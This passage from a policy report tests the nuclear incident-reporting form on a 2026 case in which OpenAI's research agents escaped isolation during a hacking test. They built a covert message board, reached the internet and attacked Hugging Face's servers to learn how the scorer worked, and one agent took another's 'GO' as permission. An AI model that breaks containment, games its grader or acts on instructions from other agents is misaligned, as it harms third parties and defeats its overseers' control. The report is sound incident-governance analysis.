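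The United States did not apply that principle strictly even then. By June 1984 the NRC had safety agreements with 21 countries, including China, which had not yet opened its first nuclear power plant. GAO found that seven of the 21 had no operating power reactor. The NRC wanted every country that used American nuclear technology to have access to American safety expertise. An American AI company with customers around the world has a similar interest, since a disaster abroad could damage its business and lead to new restrictions.

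Countries without developers can also contribute, most obviously by reporting harm on their own territory. A developer can see what its agent did but may not know what happened afterwards on someone else's server. A hospital that finds altered records could tell its government, and the developer might then learn of the incident weeks earlier than it would from its own logs. However, victims often notice nothing, as in the Medicare break-in, so a country would need better monitoring before it could contribute much this way.

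Test results are probably a better contribution. Britain has few AI developers, but its AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, about six times that of its American counterpart. A smaller country such as Singapore could specialise in checking whether safeguards that work in English also work in Malay or Tamil. A developer that had not tested those languages would learn something about its own model, and the report would reveal nothing about how a rival had trained one.

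An affected country can also give investigators access to the systems that an agent entered. Only the owner of those systems can show which files the agent changed and whether it left anything behind. Such access would have been valuable in the 2026 test breaches, where Anthropic's recreation could not reproduce the real internet. It also gives the country some bargaining power, because it can ask for the developer's logs in exchange for its own, and the two sets together would show more than either does alone.

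Contributions would still be unequal, but the nuclear system never required equal ones. It took into account the number of reactors on each side, and a few reports a year from a small country were acceptable. An AI database could likewise expect each member to contribute according to what it has. Governments with frontier developers would report on those companies' models, while the others would report harm, share tests and help investigators.

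Warnings should not depend on these contributions, however. If an AI agent has entered a hospital's computers in a country that has never filed a report, the developer's government should still tell that country at once. The notification convention already entitles a country that could be physically affected by a nuclear accident to a warning, even if it has no reactor and no operating experience to give in return.

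## Filling in the nuclear report form for an AI incident

The participating governments will have to agree on what goes into a report. The detailed report in the OECD text has twelve items, and it is easy to try them on a real AI incident before anyone designs a new form. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a good test case because both companies published accounts of it and OpenAI let outside researchers read many of its records.

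### What happened

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training research models that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended many of the agents in this training to work alone and without internet access. On 12 May, one of them left a note in a shared internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the note and added their own. By the end of the month, the agents had an improvised message board and a way onto the internet.

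An internal OpenAI team noticed both the board and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the agents, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. When the agents overloaded the service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and, as a side effect, erased the board. The response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

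Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden text. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most of which took place between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied private data, including four code repositories.

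The attack could not have improved the agents' test results. Many of the tasks were probably impossible, and the agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden texts without solving the tasks. They expected the automated scorer to check how they had got each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems prompted a wider investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped the companies recognize that they were probably investigating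 the same incident. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

### The twelve items

The table fills in the nuclear form from the accounts by OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face.

| Nuclear item | AI counterpart | What is publicly known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant, unit and licensee | Developer and exact model | OpenAI; an unreleased research model (about 95% of the agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | A single stable name for the research model |
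| 2. Date | First sign, start and end | First note on 12 May; attack on 11–13 July | Exact times of most individual actions |
| 3. Reactor type and manufacturer | Type of model and how the developer trained it | Similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; trained to be persistent and to work with other agents | Some training details, which OpenAI redacted |
| 4. Authorised power output | Limits on computing, tools and access | No direct internet access; some agents could reason for far longer than OpenAI's products allow | The exact limits |
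| 5. Systems affected | The developer's systems and other people's | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face, a customer's application on the cloud service Modal, an account on another platform | The other platform's name |
| 6. Initial condition | Task, instructions and active safeguards | A difficult hacking test, with reduced safeguards and no monitoring of the agents' written reasoning | The exact prompt |
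| 7. How staff detected it | The same | Hugging Face's own monitoring; an OpenAI alert on 19 July | A full explanation of why OpenAI did not act on earlier signs |
| 8. Radiation exposure or release | Harm to people, loss of data or money, stolen models | Loss of credentials and limited private data; no effect on OpenAI's customer data | An agreed scale of harm |
| 9. Description | The same | Reports of 37 pages (OpenAI) and 91 pages (METR), and Hugging Face's own | A small share of the agents' messages and actions |
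| 10. Possible causes | Training, task and surroundings | Impossible tasks, persistence, agents that adopted one another's goals | An independent check of how the training contributed |
| 11. Lessons | The same | Shared services can defeat isolation; internal tests need monitoring | Whether other developers' models would do the same in this test |
| 12. Actions taken or planned | The same | OpenAI stopped the tests, withdrew the research model and extended its monitoring | Independent evidence that the changes work |

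Most of the form carries over with modest changes, though the fourth and eighth items are the hardest to adapt. For the fourth, a reactor has an authorised power output, which shows a foreign reader how hard it was allowed to run. No authority had set a comparable limit for these agents, so the item can record only what OpenAI chose. For the eighth, radiation doses have units and legal limits, but there is no agreed way to judge whether losing four private code repositories is worse than losing a few hundred rows of customer data.

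Even the model's name differs between accounts. OpenAI's public post uses "Internal Model 1", while METR uses HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". An official who received both accounts might reasonably think they described two research models. Unreleased models would need a registration number, or at least one name that the developer uses with everyone.

The form also assumes that whoever files the report knows which plant had the event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) could have supplied the dates, the affected systems and how its staff detected the intrusion, but not the model, its task or its safeguards. An AI database would therefore need to accept two partial reports, one from the victim and one from the developer, and have somebody compare them. The contact on 17 July shows that it isn't enough for the two companies to talk, since they made the connection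 only after OpenAI had found the credentials.

### What a restricted version could add

Few of the gaps in the table concern information that would help an attacker. For example, OpenAI's technical report omits the exact prompt, and the company did not answer a question about the omission, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). METR says only that the instructions limited each agent to one specified weakness and warned that the agent would fail if it used another route.

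Other developers have a practical reason to want the exact words. OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it used the standing instructions and supporting software from its ordinary products, so an engineer elsewhere cannot draw many conclusions without knowing the original setup.

METR gave OpenAI a fuller, private version of its report with more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI could also redact any other non-public information. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A restricted database could hold the private version with little extra writing, if OpenAI agreed to share it.

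The form should also record who or what analysed the evidence. Nuclear reports rarely need this because the equipment involved in an event does not usually help investigate it. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the researchers took some time to notice. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's behaviour had been plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

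### The eight reporting criteria

The OECD text has eight criteria for deciding whether an event belongs in the system. An event needs to meet only one of them.

| Nuclear criterion | Does it fit AI? | Did the Hugging Face attack meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Significant release of, or exposure to, radioactive material | Needs a new definition of release and of a significant amount | Probably, because private data left Hugging Face |
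| 2. Significant degradation of safety systems | Fits, if the report lists the safeguards that should have been working | Yes, the isolation failed |
| 3. Deficiencies in design, operation or safety evaluation | Fits | Yes |
| 4. Generic problems | Fits | Yes, the behaviour kept recurring from May |
| 5. Significant action by the safety authority after an incident | Needs a new definition, since few authorities can order a change | No such order is mentioned in the companies' accounts |
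| 6. Near misses | Fits, with a threshold | The events of May and June did |
| 7. Unusual external events, such as earthquakes and floods | Needs a new definition that covers attacks and tampering | Yes for Hugging Face, no for OpenAI |
| 8. Significant public interest, if relevant to safety | Fits | Yes |

The near-miss criterion would have been the most useful. Nuclear deadlines are slow for software, but if OpenAI had treated what its staff saw in late May as reportable, the old one-month limit would have required a short report by late June, about two weeks before the attack. The greater benefit might have been inside OpenAI, where somebody would have had to explain the message board in writing and a manager would probably have had to read the explanation.

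A report in June might not have prevented anything. The agents had also used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 26 May, in unrelated training work, but it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before the later investigation. A vague warning about agents leaving notes for each other would have given Hugging Face little to act on.

The near-miss criterion also needs a limit, because models often look for shortcuts in training, and OpenAI describes preventing this as a constant effort. A workable rule might be to report any case where an agent gets past a barrier its developer relied on to contain it, whether or not it causes harm. The internet access in May would qualify, but copying an answer from a website the agent was allowed to visit would not.

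The criterion on generic problems fits well. The early notes were a series of incidents, none of which mattered much on its own. METR also mentions that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, so the problem is probably not unique to OpenAI.

### How other designs compare

The OECD's framework for reporting AI incidents has 29 criteria, more than twice as many items as its nuclear form. It draws heavily on the categories the OECD uses to classify AI systems, such as the people affected, the economic setting, the data and the task. These categories are useful for comparing incidents across countries and industries, but less so for a research model under test, which had no customers and little or no economic setting. The nuclear form gives more weight to what went wrong and what the operator did about it.

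*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a template form that falls somewhere between the two. It has a field for the release date of each system involved, which OpenAI's research model never had. The boxes for intended use include hiring, medical diagnosis and content generation, so OpenAI would have had to tick "other". But the form also covers four things that mattered in July and have no separate items on the nuclear form: the system's autonomy, its connections to outside tools, its interaction with other systems and any safeguards relevant to the incident.

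The most useful guide to causes is by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. They divide causes into three groups, and the Hugging Face attack has examples of each:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate.
- Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, in this case the impossible tasks and a shared service through which agents could reach one another.
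- Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

Dividing the causes this way makes it easier to see who can fix each one. The developer can change the training, whoever runs the test can remove impossible tasks, and both can check how agents respond to instructions from strangers. Under the nuclear form's single item, "possible causes", a company could name one cause and leave out the others.

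Ezell and colleagues also separate what belongs in a report from what a developer should keep in case an investigator asks. The report should contain the exact model version, the tools the agent had, and activity logs with the sensitive parts removed. The developer should keep the complete logs and further documentation on the model and its tools. In serious cases, investigators might also need access to the model itself. This division suits a restricted exchange because foreign officials get enough to understand the incident without receiving everything the developer holds.

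The logs have to be kept long enough to cover the whole incident, though. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, with exceptions, and recommend something similar for complete activity logs, with longer storage for riskier uses. But 68 days passed between the first note on OpenAI's message board and the alert that exposed the attack, so a 30-day limit on test records would have deleted the earliest ones before the alert.

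Access to the model can also conflict with safety. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the attack, and METR could not question it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could rerun the incident with the model that caused most of it. An AI form should therefore record whether the developer has preserved the model and under what conditions an investigator could test it.

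Some proposals would require developers to notify the government within 24 hours. As with the state laws, whether a developer meets the deadline depends largely on when the period begins. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day, so it could easily have met a deadline that ran from that discovery. If the period had begun when an employee first saw agents reach the internet without permission, OpenAI would have missed the deadline by almost two months. Starting from that first observation is better for a system meant to catch precursors.

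Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), compares reporting in nine industries. It focuses more on the institution around the form than on the form itself, including who reports, who receives the reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. The OECD text could leave some of these questions to national regulators that already existed, but the designers of an AI database would have to settle more of them themselves.

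### Incidents per what?

Once reports arrive, people will want to know whether AI is becoming safer. Nuclear analysts can at least divide the number of events by reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year), but AI has no agreed unit of use.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that raw incident counts do not distinguish a more harmful system from one that more people use. It addresses this by estimating exposure and harm separately. But exposure to AI can be measured in users, conversations, tasks, hours of work or computing, and the choice can change the result.

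Suppose two companies report their incidents for the same year. Company A's agents do fewer tasks than Company B's, but each task takes them two hours rather than half an hour.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 30 |
| Tasks | 2 million | 10 million |
| Agent-hours | 4 million | 5 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 6 | 3 |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 3 | 6 |

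Company B has more incidents in total than company A. It looks twice as safe per task but half as safe per hour. All of these figures are correct, and each company would no doubt publish the one that makes it look safer.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for counting the work agents do rather than the number of agents or tasks. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they had more capacity to reason. A task that lets an agent work for days offers more chances to go wrong than a one-line question, much as a reactor that runs all year has more chances to break down than one shut for repairs. Counting hours is not ideal either, because a faster computer does more work in an hour.

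The numerator, the number of incidents, is uncertain too. The attack could count as one incident, as about 700 if each agent counts separately, or as several if each affected organisation does. Governments would need to settle on a counting rule before comparing incident rates.

Companies may also refuse to supply the denominator for an incident rate. OpenAI had METR leave out some quantities for commercial reasons, and rivals would value knowing how much computing is behind a product. A restricted database could ask for broad ranges, such as 1 million to 10 million agent-hours. Even then, a rate would partly measure how willing a company is to report. The nuclear agencies have had a good unit for the denominator for decades and still warn against judging safety from the number of IRS reports. An AI database could be useful for learning without any rates, so its founders should probably not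 wait for them before starting it.

### Procedures worth copying

Naming a coordinator is the easiest procedure to copy. At OpenAI, one team had seen the message board, but the team dealing with the damage did not know enough about what the first team had seen. A coordinator inside each developer could collect such observations, and a national coordinator could ask for them. The national coordinator would also need technical help. METR estimates that its analysis of this one incident used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free.

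The July attack also supports the two-stage report. According to The Decoder, METR has argued that a full investigation of an agent's behaviour could take weeks or months, while a narrower first one could establish basic facts sooner. OpenAI published a first statement within a day of making the connection and a technical report 37 days after it, well within the three months the OECD text allows.

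The OECD's provision for later corrections would also be useful. METR first worked with about 285 agent records. After it pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, and METR substantially revised its findings. If METR had published after its first visit, its account would have been less complete and possibly misleading. Investigators should therefore state in the first AI report how much of the evidence they have seen.

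A closed meeting could bring out details that written reports leave out. At Black Hat, a security conference, OpenAI's staff showed messages that the agents had left for one another. Forlini notes that the technical report published three weeks later did not include these messages, although OpenAI's shorter post on the same day quoted some. Meeting once a year would be too infrequent for AI. A short online meeting every month or two would be more useful, with one longer meeting a year to discuss how the system is working.

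The public digest would also have to come out much faster than the nuclear agencies' Blue Books. A two-page AI digest every three months would be enough to tell the public that, say, agents at three companies had found ways to communicate without permission. The digest would add little to the companies' own reports on an incident as well documented as this one, but it would be much more useful for incidents that no company has published.

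### Possible hosts

The OECD is the most obvious host. Its Nuclear Energy Agency ran the original reporting system, and the organisation has already defined an AI incident and drawn up reporting criteria. Its Council could adopt a recommendation similar to the nuclear one without negotiating a treaty. The main drawback is that China, India and Singapore are not members. The OECD's AI incident monitor also relies on news reports, so its staff would need new skills to handle confidential logs.

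The network of government AI institutes has more of the right expertise. Some of these institutes already test advanced models and know the people who build them, so they could judge whether a report made technical sense. But most are not regulators, and few could require a company to supply a report. They may also have incidents of their own. Britain's institute was running the test in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions online, and a host that investigates its own tests would have a conflict of interest. China was also not a founding member of the network.

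A new body could admit China from the beginning and write its rules specifically for AI. But it would start with no staff, no secure database and no track record of keeping secrets, and governments would have to agree on who pays for it.

The best choice for now is probably to combine the first two. The OECD could run the database, and the institutes could check that the reports make technical sense. If an incident occurred during an institute's own test, another country's institute would review it. Countries outside the OECD would need a way to join, as the Soviet Union and others did when the IAEA opened its parallel nuclear system. The arrangement might remain limited to allies, but waiting for a body that everybody accepts could mean no exchange for several years.

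### Models change faster than reports

Developers may change their models every month, so a report that takes three months could describe a model that nobody uses any more. The Hugging Face attack is an extreme example. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, five days after linking its agents to the attack. By the time the technical report came out on 26 August, no one could run the model.

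The report was still useful, because much of what went wrong did not depend on that model. Any developer can set an impossible task by mistake, leave a shared service within reach of its agents or forget to monitor a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, already a public product, had also taken part. Replacing the first model would not have prevented what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of one of OpenAI's own services.

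Technical fixes can become outdated even sooner than models. The agents had a new message board within three days of OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July, so a report that described only the old board and how OpenAI closed it would have been out of date almost immediately. An explanation that agents with impossible tasks tended to look for one another would still have been accurate.

The objection is much stronger for measurements. The hundredfold reduction that OpenAI found, for example, applies to particular models, instructions and software, and may not hold for the next release.

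Shortening the three-month limit would help a little, but good investigations take time, and a rushed one can spread the wrong explanation. Splitting each report into two parts would be better. One part would list the details likely to go out of date, such as the model version and its settings, with the date they were last correct. The other would describe the conditions that allowed the failure. Before filing the detailed report, the developer would repeat the test on its current model, in a properly isolated environment, and state whether the behaviour still occurred.
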